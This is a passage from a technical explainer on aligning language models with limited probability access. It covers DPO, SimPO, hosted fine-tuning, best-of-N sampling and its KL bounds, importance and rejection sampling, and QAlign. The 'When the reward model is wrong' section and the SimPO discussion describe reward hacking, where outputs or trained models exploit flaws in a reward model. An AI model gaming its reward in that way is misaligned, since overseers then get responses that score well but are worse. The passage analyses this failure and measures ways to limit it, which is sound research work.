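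Researchers disagree about the root cause. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blame BF16, the number format in which most models are trained. It is less precise than the older FP16 format. The next number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. They report that switching to FP16 almost eliminates the mismatch. They also argue that corrections add about 25% to the computation needed for training and leave the weights tuned for the training engine, although users will get responses from the serving engine. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead treats the mismatch as growing during training as gradients become noisier, and its method lowers the learning rate when responses suddenly get longer. The two explanations are compatible, because removing the numerical differences was enough to stabilise the runs with matching engines, but a lower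 learning rate might also have kept those differences from growing.

Sampling settings can also create a mismatch. If the sampler uses top-p and the trainer doesn't, the recorded text comes from a different distribution than the one the trainer is updating. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training software, technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 that disclosed how they sampled, 7 had an uncorrected mismatch of this kind.

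These results are a reason for caution when combining an API's logprobs with those of a model the user runs. The API's logprobs come from a serving engine with its own number format, batching and perhaps top-p, and the user has no second engine to check them against. An error that is harmless when ranking a few responses can ruin a long training run.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and needs no reward model or sampling during training. It assumes that the probability of people preferring the first response is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). As the first section showed, the reward can be written as beta times the log-ratio of policy to reference model, plus beta × ln Z. Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward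 is subtracted from the other. The loss for a pair is

−ln σ(beta × [ln(p(w)/q(w)) − ln(p(l)/q(l))])

where w is the preferred response, l the rejected one, p the policy's sequence probability and q the reference model's.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one. The difference is 5, and multiplying by beta gives a margin of 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.622, so the loss is −ln 0.622, or 0.474. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693.

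The gradient raises the preferred response's logprob and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight of beta × σ(−margin). In the example, σ(−margin) falls from 0.5 at the start of training to σ(−0.5) = 0.378. Pairs that the policy already orders well therefore have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

Each pair requires four sequence logprobs, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Only the policy's logprobs need gradients. The pairs don't change during training, so the trainer can compute the reference model's logprobs once and store them. The method uses no old policy, so it avoids the ratio that caused so much trouble in the previous section's experiments with GRPO.

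DPO can train on responses from any model, including an API model that returns only text. Ideally, the reference model is the one that wrote the responses. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest training a substitute on the preferred responses and using it as both the reference model and the starting point. DPO can therefore work without the original model's probabilities, but the trainer must still be able to change the weights of the model being trained.

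### Losses without a reference model

DPO can give the preferred response a higher log-ratio than the rejected one and still leave the rejected one more likely under the policy. In the worked example, suppose both responses have 40 tokens, and the reference model gave the preferred one a sequence logprob of -60 and the rejected one -40. With the same log-ratios of +2 and -3, the policy now gives them -58 and -43, so the rejected response is still e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as likely as the preferred one. This is common in practice. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average logprob per token in only about half of the training pairs.

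Their alternative loss drops the reference model and compares those averages directly:

−ln σ(beta × [average logprob of w − average logprob of l] − gamma)

Gamma is the margin by which the preferred response must outscore the other. In this loss, beta only scales the difference and no longer penalizes drift. In the example, the average logprob is -1.45 for the preferred response and -1.075 for the other. With beta at 2 and gamma at 0.5, the loss is 1.50, so the policy is strongly updated on a pair that DPO had treated as already fairly well ordered. Two other losses, CPO and ORPO, also use only the policy's logprobs, while IPO and KTO keep the reference model.

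SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which GPT-4 Turbo judges the responses. The advantage may depend on the model. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a replication in which reference-free losses were 2 to 4 points ahead on one 8-billion-parameter model, but on another, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. The best accuracy at predicting which response in a pair people preferred was 51.2%, hardly better than guessing, so the replication is weak evidence either way.

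To limit drift without a reference model, Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data, and they report that the KL divergence stayed low. That may work only because the pairs are fixed. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that the core of SimPO corresponds to a reinforcement learning objective that rewards variety instead of closeness to a reference model. When they used this objective to train models on their own fresh samples, models of all three sizes learned to exploit the reward model at a learning rate where training with a KL penalty worked well. The middle-sized model, with 2.8 billion parameters, also did so at lower rates and never improved on its starting point. These were single runs on one summarisation task, but they suggest keeping the reference model whenever the policy generates its own training data. If the reference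 model is open-weight, getting its logprobs takes only memory and computing time.

### Training on selected samples, and evolution strategies

A simpler method, usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, is to sample many responses, keep the best and train on them as if they were human-written examples. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a version that keeps the highest-scoring responses to each prompt, typically those a checker marks correct. The method needs only the policy's logprob for the selected text, with its gradient. It doesn't use logprobs from the old policy or the reference model.

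When responses are scored only as right or wrong, a model that learned the selected responses perfectly would reproduce the starting model's distribution restricted to correct answers. The reward-weighted distribution approaches this same distribution as beta approaches zero. If 25% of the starting model's responses were correct, the KL divergence of the restricted distribution from the original would be ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Training only on correct samples therefore keeps the policy fairly close to the starting model without a KL penalty, as long as correct answers aren't rare.

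The method discards wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from them. In *DeepSeekMath*'s tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better, partly because it also lowers the probability of wrong responses. Selecting from the current policy's samples also worked better than selecting from the starting model's, though the difference appeared only later in training. Refreshing the samples a few times is still much simpler than full reinforcement learning. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), the repeated version of sample selection updates its sampling policy 3 times, compared with 300 for GRPO.

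Evolution strategies avoid logprobs. The trainer makes many copies of the model, adds a different set of random numbers to the weights of each, and has every copy answer the same prompts. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the update as the average of the random changes, each multiplied by its copy's normalised reward. If adding to a weight tends to raise the reward, that weight goes up. No gradient passes through the network, and the scorer needs only the text.

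Evolution strategies once seemed hopeless for models with billions of weights, but Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune every weight of models that large in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. Some earlier methods tried one random direction per update, while *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) gives every response its own perturbation, which allows far larger populations. The basic update has no KL penalty, and adding one would require logprobs from both the policy and the reference model. Evolution strategies also require write access to the weights, so an API user can't apply them to the provider's model.

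### What a hosted fine-tuning service does

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider runs the training on its own computers and the customer supplies the data. The provider has all the logprobs and gradients it needs, so the customer can train a model without seeing a single probability. OpenAI has offered three forms:

| OpenAI's method | Customer supplies | Closest method above |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Example responses | Training on selected samples |
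| DPO | Pairs of preferred and rejected responses | DPO |
| Reinforcement | Prompts and a grader | PPO or GRPO |

Supervised fine-tuning lets a customer do rejection-sampling fine-tuning of a closed model using only text. The customer samples responses from the API model, scores them with any reward model, and uploads the highest-scoring ones as training examples.

Each DPO example has a prompt and two responses, and training covers only single-turn conversations. According to OpenAI's guide to direct preference optimization, the customer can set beta between 0 and 2 or let the platform choose it. Higher values keep the model closer to its previous behaviour because each pair stops affecting training sooner. In the worked example, where the difference in log-ratios is 5, a beta of 2 gives a margin of 10 and a loss of 0.00005, so the pair has almost no further effect. At 0.1, the value in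 OpenAI's sample request, the same pair still has most of its initial weight. OpenAI recommends supervised fine-tuning on some of the preferred responses first. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists batch size, learning-rate multiplier and number of passes through the data as the other DPO settings.

For reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer writes a grader that gives each response a numerical score. The grader can be a simple text comparison, a prompt for another model or a weighted mix of the two. According to OpenAI's brief description of the training, the platform samples several responses per prompt, scores them and applies policy-gradient updates. OpenAI does not specify whether there is a KL penalty. The main metrics are the average rewards on the training and validation data, and neither measures distance from the starting model.

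A customer can pause the job and test the partly trained model. Stopping early is a crude substitute for a stronger KL penalty. Microsoft (2026), which sells reinforcement fine-tuning through its Foundry platform, advises customers to look at outputs throughout training and keep a separate evaluation set, because scores can rise while the responses get worse. It prefers fixed checks to model graders where the task allows.

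The provider also decides whether the customer may use the fine-tuned model. OpenAI tests each model trained with DPO in 13 safety categories, from harassment to advice on committing crimes, and blocks deployment if too many responses in a category fail. This protects the public, but it could also stop a researcher from deliberately training a badly behaved model to study it.

### The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI

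OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning could no longer start jobs from 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI extended the restriction to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model.

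Reinforcement fine-tuning was due to end sooner in practice, because OpenAI supported it only on o4-mini and had scheduled both the original and fine-tuned versions of that model to shut down on 23 October 2026. DPO was available only on three models in the GPT-4.1 family. The smallest was due to shut down on the same date, and the other two date from April 2025. Even customers who still have access cannot use hosted DPO on any GPT-5 or GPT-6 model.

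Microsoft expanded its fine-tuning service just before OpenAI began to close its own. On 16 April 2026, it made o4-mini training available in 13 Azure regions at lower per-token rates than its standard option, and added three GPT-4.1 models as graders. It advises customers to start with o4-mini and move to larger models once the reward signal and training loop seem to be working well. A customer who wants to choose the loss, set the KL penalty and inspect the logprobs has to train an open-weight model on their own or rented hardware.

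## Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling lets a user who can't train a model choose among its responses. The user sends the same prompt N times, scores every response and keeps the one with the highest score. The method needs only the N responses and their scores, so it works with any API model that returns text. It doesn't need the model's probabilities, although papers often plot its results against KL divergence, which can give that impression. The scores can come from an open-weight reward model, a program that runs tests, or a second API model used as a judge.

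In the router example from the first section, the base model gives the vague answer A with probability 0.6, the terse answer B with 0.3 and the clear answer C with 0.1, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.6^4, or 0.13. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9^4, or 0.34. It returns B with the remaining probability, 0.53. The expected score rises from 0.50 to 1.21. This is close to the 1.26 of the reward-weighted distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model, which is the highest score possible at that divergence.

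### A KL bound without logprobs

The KL divergence between best-of-N and the base model has an upper limit that depends only on N. The proof replaces probabilities with ranks. Give each possible response a percentile u, the share of the base model's responses that score lower, and suppose for now that scores never tie. A single random response is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of N lands below u only if all N responses do, which has probability u^N. The density of the winner's percentile is the derivative of this, N × u^(N−1), compared with 1 for a single draw. The log ratio in the KL formula is therefore ln N + (N − 1) × ln u. For the winner, ln u averages −1/N, so

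KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Scores can tie, for example when the model writes the same text twice. A response with probability 0.3 then covers a range of percentiles. Merging these percentiles into one outcome can lower the KL divergence but never raise it, so the formula is then an upper bound. Many papers quoted it as the exact value until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only a bound.

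The table compares the bound with the exact divergence in the router example. Prices assume 1,000-token responses at $40 per million output tokens.

| N | KL bound (nats) | Exact KL, router example | Expected score, router example | Price per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | $0.04 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.21 | $0.16 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.62 | 1.81 | $0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.29 | 2.00 | $2.56 |
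| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.30 | 2.00 | $40.00 |

The bound becomes loose here because C has a probability of 0.1, so even a policy that always answers C is only ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from the base model. In Beirami and colleagues' coin-flip example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also prove that the gap is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the likeliest response. If no response has a probability above 1 in 100,000, the gap for best-of-16 is less than 0.005 nats. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long answers but can be far too high for one-word verdicts.

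The tighter estimate uses the base model's probability for the winning response, which a text-only API does not return. However, the bound is loose mainly when the winning response is likely enough to appear several times among the N draws. In that case, how often it appears gives a rough estimate of the missing probability.

Hidden reasoning does not affect the bound, because only the visible answers are ranked. The bound requires the answers to be drawn independently, which a watermark may prevent.

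### The price of more samples

For large N, the bound is close to ln N − 1, so each extra nat multiplies the number of samples, and the price, by about 2.7. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 and 10 nats when they trained GPT-2. Best-of-N needs about 1,100 and 60,000 samples to reach those values, which would cost $44 and $2,400 per answer at the prices above.

Comparing best-of-N with a trained model by KL divergence makes best-of-N look worse than it is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. Matching a trained model's divergence is therefore a poor way to choose N.

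Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of N responses outscores a single new response at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16.

Hidden reasoning can cost more than the answers. If each response comes with 4,000 reasoning tokens and the provider bills them as output, a single response costs $0.20 and best-of-16 costs $3.20, plus the cost of scoring. The requests can run in parallel, so the waiting time grows much less than the price. Choosing after each block of text, instead of once at the end, can achieve a similar trade-off with about a tenth of the samples.

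### When the reward model is wrong

Suppose the router example has a fourth response, D, which repeats "problem solved" over and over. The base model writes it once in a thousand samples, but a flaw in the reward model gives it a score of 10. Best-of-N returns D whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 1.6% of the time with 16 samples, 6.2% with 64 and 63% with 1,000. With more samples, the average score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

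Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of the effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. Its preferences served as training data for smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which then picked the best of N responses. As N grew, the large model's score for the winners first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve was

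true score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the small reward model. The authors chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The peak is at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and has lost a third of its gain by 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given divergence in its reinforcement learning runs. The penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early, though the paper warns that this result may depend on the training settings. In best-of-N sampling, the equivalent is to use a smaller N, which needs no logprobs.

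The largest useful N depends on the reward model's training data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and tested them with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the logarithm itself fitted almost equally well. Under either fit, each doubling of the data adds little to the peak gain.

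Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here s is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, further sampling cannot raise the limit. With p at 0.01, this happens at about 56 samples for 1,000 comparisons and about 5,400 samples for 100,000. The formula shows why N should grow with the data, but it can't be used to set N because nobody knows p for a real reward model.

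The decline can start early with a weak reward model. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) reports it beyond 32 samples with reward models trained on at most a few thousand comparisons. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a quarter of the labels were wrong and the decline began after 16 samples.

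The practical solution is to choose N by testing it on a set of prompts for which the user has trustworthy judgements. One pool of 64 responses per prompt is enough to test every smaller N, because a response's rank in the pool determines how often it would be selected from a random subset. For 200 prompts, the pools would cost $512 at the prices above, and judging the responses may well cost more.

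### Soft and pessimistic selection

Soft best-of-N picks one of the N responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(reward / beta), instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. It needs only samples and their scores. As N grows, its output approaches the reward-weighted distribution, but sampling from that distribution exactly requires other methods.

The user can also use the scores to bound the divergence of soft best-of-N. To do this, the user converts the N weights to shares that sum to one and subtracts the entropy of the shares from ln N. For example, at a beta of 1, four responses with scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2 have shares of 0.08, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.61, which give 0.34 nats. Phan and colleagues prove that the average of this number over many pools is never below the true divergence. This average also exceeds the divergence of the reward-weighted distribution by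 less than 0.69 nats. In a test with eight possible outputs, where they could calculate the true divergence, the estimate stayed close to it.

Soft selection limits drift but offers little protection against a large scoring error. At a beta of 1, response D has a weight of e^10, or about 22,000, and its probability approaches 91% as N grows. Raising beta to 5 cuts D's probability to 0.7%, but the good answer C then has a probability of only 13%, barely more than under the base model.

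Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a more pessimistic rule, in which a response's weight grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. The weight is

max(0, (reward − c) / beta)

and the constant c makes the weights average to one over the samples. This is the exact optimum when the penalty for drift is the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large probability ratios more heavily than KL divergence does. In the router example with a beta of 1, c is −0.49 and D has a weight of 10.49, so its final probability is about 1%. C has a probability of 25%, nearly twice what soft selection gave it for a similar level of protection.

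To apply the rule, the user draws N responses and calculates c from their scores. The user then goes through a second batch of responses, accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and uses the first accepted response as the answer. Huang and colleagues allow methods in their framework to use logprobs, but this one doesn't.

An experiment compared the pessimistic rule with best-of-8,192 on grade-school maths problems, using the small open-weight model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to an ordinary response, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the two strongest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, and best-of-N was slightly ahead. The comparison gives the pessimistic rule an advantage, because it uses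 the rule's best beta but keeps N at 8,192. A smaller N would have avoided much of the loss. The rule is therefore most useful to someone who distrusts the reward model and has no data for choosing N, although they must still choose beta.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts between the exponential and linear rules for each prompt, based on how the top scores are spread. If many responses score close to the maximum, the method moves towards linear weights, because errors at the top are then the main danger. If high scores are rare, it moves towards exponential weights to avoid missing a good answer. Like the other two methods, it needs only samples and scores.

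In tests with up to 1,024 samples on maths and multiple-choice questions, best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically lost accuracy as N grew, and the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails was more accurate than the pessimistic rule and avoided the later decline. According to the paper, however, its measure of the spread is noisy below 50 samples, and 50 samples would cost $2 per answer at the prices above. At N = 16, the measure would use the top five scores.

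### Variants that use the model's probabilities

A KL penalty can also apply to each candidate separately. A policy that always returns response y has a KL divergence of −ln q(y) from the base model, where q(y) is the base model's probability for y. The user would then keep the response with the highest value of

reward + beta × ln q(y)

This requires one sequence logprob per candidate. An interface that returns logprobs for the text it has just generated would be enough, provided there is no hidden reasoning.

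Users without logprobs lose little in best-of-N sampling. Jinnai and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty, which requires logprobs, did not improve on plain best-of-N in most cases. The penalty varies widely between ordinary responses. For one question about Broadway actors, it ranged from 627 to 5,870 nats over 128 samples. The penalty also doesn't account for the similarity between "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it".

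Their alternative compares the candidates with one another. A separate model converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The user then increases each response's reward by beta times its average similarity to all the candidates. An odd response such as D gets a smaller increase because it resembles few of the others. The method needs only text. Comparing every pair of 128 candidates takes about 8,000 comparisons, but with cosine similarity, the measure they used, comparing each response with the average of the normalised lists gives the same result in 128.

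The method beat plain best-of-N in most tests. The tests used weak reward models whose rankings correlated at 0.32 to 0.40 with those of a stronger one. About ten prompts with trusted scores were enough to choose beta. Other models did all the judging, so it is unclear whether people would prefer the selected responses.

The model's own certainty can replace the reward model. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. With V tokens in the vocabulary, certainty at one position is the average of −ln(V × p) over all V tokens, where p is a token's probability. The score of a response is the average certainty over its positions. The four-word distribution from the first section, with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, has a certainty of 0.20. A distribution with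 probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has a certainty of 2.08.

Every token in the vocabulary counts equally in this average, however unlikely it is, so the measure needs the full distribution. For GPT-2, a top-20 list would supply only 20 of the 50,257 terms. A user with only the logprobs of the sampled tokens could average those instead, but this worked less well with 16 or more samples. It also tended to favour responses that never reached an answer, often because they had become repetitive.

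Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, needs no probabilities and did better than certainty. The table shows average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of maths and code-reasoning problems, with results for 8 samples and for 32 or 64 samples averaged together.

| Selection method | Needs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | Text | 47.9% |
| Asking the model to pick the most consistent response | Text | 51.2% |
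| Self-certainty | Full next-token distributions | 52.7% |
| Majority voting | Text | 56.2% |
| Voting weighted by certainty rank | Full next-token distributions | 56.5% |

Full access to the distributions therefore added about 0.4 points to what a text-only user could get, and that figure comes from the best of several weightings. Kang and colleagues also cite studies in which well-trained reward models beat majority voting, so a separate scorer may help more than access to logits.

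Certainty is more useful where answers can't be matched to each other, as in writing code. Choosing code responses by certainty gave better results than the default output for both models tested. The text-only alternative, asking the model to choose among its own responses, helped the 32-billion-parameter model less than certainty did and made the 8-billion-parameter model worse.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

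Best-of-N sampling generates N responses for every query. Training a model to imitate the selected responses moves the extra computation to the training stage, after which the model generates only one response per query. The simplest way to do this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, described in the previous section.

Jinnai and colleagues used DPO instead, with the selected response as preferred and the lowest-scoring response as rejected. Training on responses selected by their similarity method gave better results than training on those selected by plain best-of-N. They drew 128 responses for each of 9,690 instructions in one dataset. Generating that many 1,000-token responses with an API model would cost about $50,000 at the prices above.

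Other methods train the model to match the best-of-N distribution itself. Hsu and colleagues attribute these methods to Amini and colleagues and to Sessa and colleagues. The log ratio of this target distribution to the base model is ln N + (N − 1) × ln u, as in the KL derivation, and the user can estimate u by scoring a batch of samples. Comparing the trained model with the target also requires logprobs from both the trained and base models, so these methods suit open-weight models.

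## Sampling from the reward-weighted distribution

Each increase in N moves best-of-N's output further towards whatever the reward model scores highest, so the method has no fixed target. Other sampling methods approximate the reward-weighted distribution for a beta that the user chooses in advance, and more computation brings them closer to it. Many of them work without logprobs because the reference model's probability appears both in the target and in the process that generates the candidates, so it cancels out.

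### Importance weighting

In importance weighting, the user draws responses from the reference model and weights each one by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the reference model. The target is t(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/beta) / Z, so the weight is

t(y) / q(y) = exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

The reference model's probability q(y) cancels, and so does Z when the user divides the weights by their sum. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and beta is 0.5. The exponentials are 1, 7.4 and 54.6, which give weights of about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87.

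Choosing one response at random with these probabilities is called soft best-of-N. The user can also keep all the responses, add up the weights of those that give the same final answer, and choose the answer with the largest total. Faria and Smith point out that this common practice, called weighted majority voting, is importance weighting applied to questions with a definite answer.

The three responses are less informative than three draws from the target because the third has most of the weight. The effective sample size, the usual measure of this, is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1.3, so the result depends almost entirely on the third response and on whether the reward model scored it correctly.

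### How many samples the target needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that importance sampling needs about e^KL samples, where KL is the KL divergence of the target from the distribution that supplies the samples. Estimates are unreliable with far fewer samples and accurate with far more. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains why KL divergence predicts this threshold better than the variance of the weights. Rare, enormous weights can make the variance infinite, while KL divergence, which averages the logarithms of the weights, stays finite. Beyond the threshold, the error bound falls only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

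The cost can easily be calculated from beta if the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The target's average reward is then s²/beta higher than the reference model's, and its KL divergence from the reference model is s²/(2 × beta²). The prices below again assume 1,000-token responses at $40 per million output tokens.

| Beta | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) | Samples (e^KL) | Price |
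|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 × s | 0.5 | 1.6 | $0.07 |
| s/2 | 2 × s | 2.0 | 7.4 | $0.30 |
| s/3 | 3 × s | 4.5 | 90 | $3.60 |
| s/4 | 4 × s | 8.0 | 2,981 | $119 |

Halving beta doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence, which raises the number of samples needed to the fourth power. Faria and Smith found that real reward scores for a single prompt usually formed two overlapping normal distributions rather than one, so the table is only a rough guide.

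With too few samples, the response distribution stays too close to the reference model, which is the safer error. Phan and colleagues prove that soft best-of-N never diverges further from the reference model than its target distribution does, however many samples the user draws.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the target. The user picks a ceiling that no reward can exceed, draws a response from the reference model and accepts it with probability

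exp((reward − ceiling) / beta)

If the response fails, the user discards it and draws another. The reference model supplies the candidates, so its probability cancels as before. In the router example with beta at 0.5 and a ceiling of 2, the vague answer A passes 1.8% of the time, the terse answer B passes 14% of the time, and the clear answer C always passes. About one draw in 6.6 passes, and the accepted answers have the target shares of 0.07 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.66 for C.

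The number of draws needed depends heavily on the ceiling. If the user doesn't know the highest possible reward and sets the ceiling at 10 to be safe, every acceptance probability falls by a factor of e^16, and one accepted answer takes about 59 million draws.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single ceiling with limits learned from data. The method generates the output in steps and decides at each step whether to accept the new piece. It estimates how good the completions of a partial output are likely to be. It also learns a limit for the next step, based on the output so far, which the estimate has only a small probability of exceeding. The user chooses that probability. A partial output with poor prospects gets a low limit, so the sampler doesn't use thousands of draws looking for an excellent continuation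 that almost never occurs. Estimates occasionally exceed the limit, which causes a small error that the paper bounds.

In a two-dimensional test problem, the learned limits achieved similar alignment to best-of-N with a seventh of the queries, and to plain rejection sampling with less than a twelfth. In a test with one fixed prompt on LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, they used 20% to 40% fewer queries than best-of-N. The method treats the model as a black box, but it has to draw the next piece repeatedly from the same partial output, which requires prefill on an ordinary language model.

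### QAlign

Metropolis-Hastings is an older algorithm that needs no ceiling. It keeps one current response, proposes a replacement, and either accepts it or keeps the current one for another step. The resulting sequence of responses is called a chain, and in the long run each response appears in it as often as the target requires. If every proposal is a completely new response from the reference model, the acceptance probability is

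min(1, exp((new reward − old reward) / beta))

This version works with text-only access. In the router example with beta at 0.5, the chain always accepts a move from A to C and accepts a move from C to A 1.8% of the time. But each new response is generated from scratch and then compared with the current one, so when good responses are rare, the chain can stay on the same response for a very long time.

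Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, keeps the beginning of the current response and replaces the rest. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a cut point uniformly at random among the tokens of the current response.
2. Keep the text before the cut and have the model write a new ending from there.
3. Score the complete new response with the reward model.
4. Accept it with probability min(1, exp(reward change / beta) × old length / new length). If it fails, the current response counts again.

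To see why no logprobs are necessary, call the shared beginning a, the old ending b and the new ending c. The target favours the new response by

exp(reward change / beta) × q(c|a) / q(b|a)

because the probability of a is the same in both. Metropolis-Hastings multiplies this by the probability of proposing the reverse move, divided by the probability of proposing the move itself:

[q(b|a) / new length] / [q(c|a) / old length]

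The probabilities of the two endings cancel, but the lengths remain because each cut point has probability 1/200 in a 200-token response and 1/250 in a 250-token one. If the reward falls by 0.5, beta is 1, and the length grows from 200 to 250 tokens, the acceptance probability is e^-0.5 × 200/250 = 0.61 × 0.8, or about 0.49.

A chain produces many responses, but the user usually wants one. QAlign takes a majority vote over the final answers. For open-ended tasks, it returns the response that shares the most words with the others.

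### QAlign's results and running cost

Faria and Smith first ran QAlign on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model trained for maths problems. They set beta to 1, at which the chain accepted about half its proposals, and drew up to 4,096 solutions per problem. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, QAlign kept improving as the budget grew, while best-of-N did better at smaller budgets but then got worse. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in those problems and adds irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable, and QAlign only matched an unweighted majority vote.

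The second experiment used general-purpose models from the open Tülu 3 family and five benchmarks covering maths, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following. Each method used 1,024 responses per question. The last row shows the results of majority voting with a version of the same model that its developers had trained with DPO.

| Method | MATH500 | TruthfulQA | Average of five benchmarks |
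|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 31.6% | 45.3% | 53.5% |
| Weighted majority vote | 53.0% | 46.1% | 59.2% |
| Majority vote | 49.4% | 43.7% | 62.3% |
| QAlign | 58.0% | 51.5% | 67.1% |
| Majority vote, DPO-trained model | 55.8% | 45.4% | 65.6% |

The comparison with best-of-N is a little unfair, since a user with test data would have chosen a much smaller N. Majority voting is the better baseline, and QAlign beat it by 4.8 points on average. QAlign's lead over the DPO-trained model comes entirely from the two benchmarks shown, and the DPO-trained model was ahead by 0.1 to 0.8 points on the other three.

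All these models have open weights. Faria and Smith note that QAlign could run on a closed model through an API, because it needs only continuations from a given beginning, but they didn't try it.

A random cut leaves half the response in place on average, so each step generates about half as many tokens as an independent response. With 1,000-token responses, 1,024 steps would cost about $20 in output, compared with $41 for the same number of independent responses. But the steps have to run one after another, which would take nearly three hours at 50 tokens per second. Running several shorter chains in parallel saves time, but gives each chain fewer steps to move away from its starting point.

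Chains can also be slow to explore. If the first 10 tokens of a 500-token response determine its approach, only 2% of random cuts fall early enough to change it, so the chain proposes a different approach about once in 50 steps and may then reject it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model of reasoning, random cuts require a number of steps at least proportional to the response's length divided by the position of the first real decision. If the cuts fall on the decisions, the number of steps grows only with the number of decisions.

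Zhou and colleagues locate decision points by looking for jumps in the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. In their test, endings regenerated from the largest jumps reached a different answer more often than those from the smallest, with 0.63 distinct answers per sample compared with 0.47. Computing entropy requires the full distribution at every position, so a text-only user could instead ask for numbered steps and cut only at the start of a step. The length ratio then becomes the old number of steps divided by the new number. Zhou and colleagues consider such rules too task-specific to be a general solution.

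### Particle methods

Particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, develop several responses at once, and each partial response is a particle. The user extends every particle by a sentence or a paragraph, weights it by an estimate of how promising it now looks, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. This step copies promising particles and drops poor ones, so the user uses little computation on responses that start badly.

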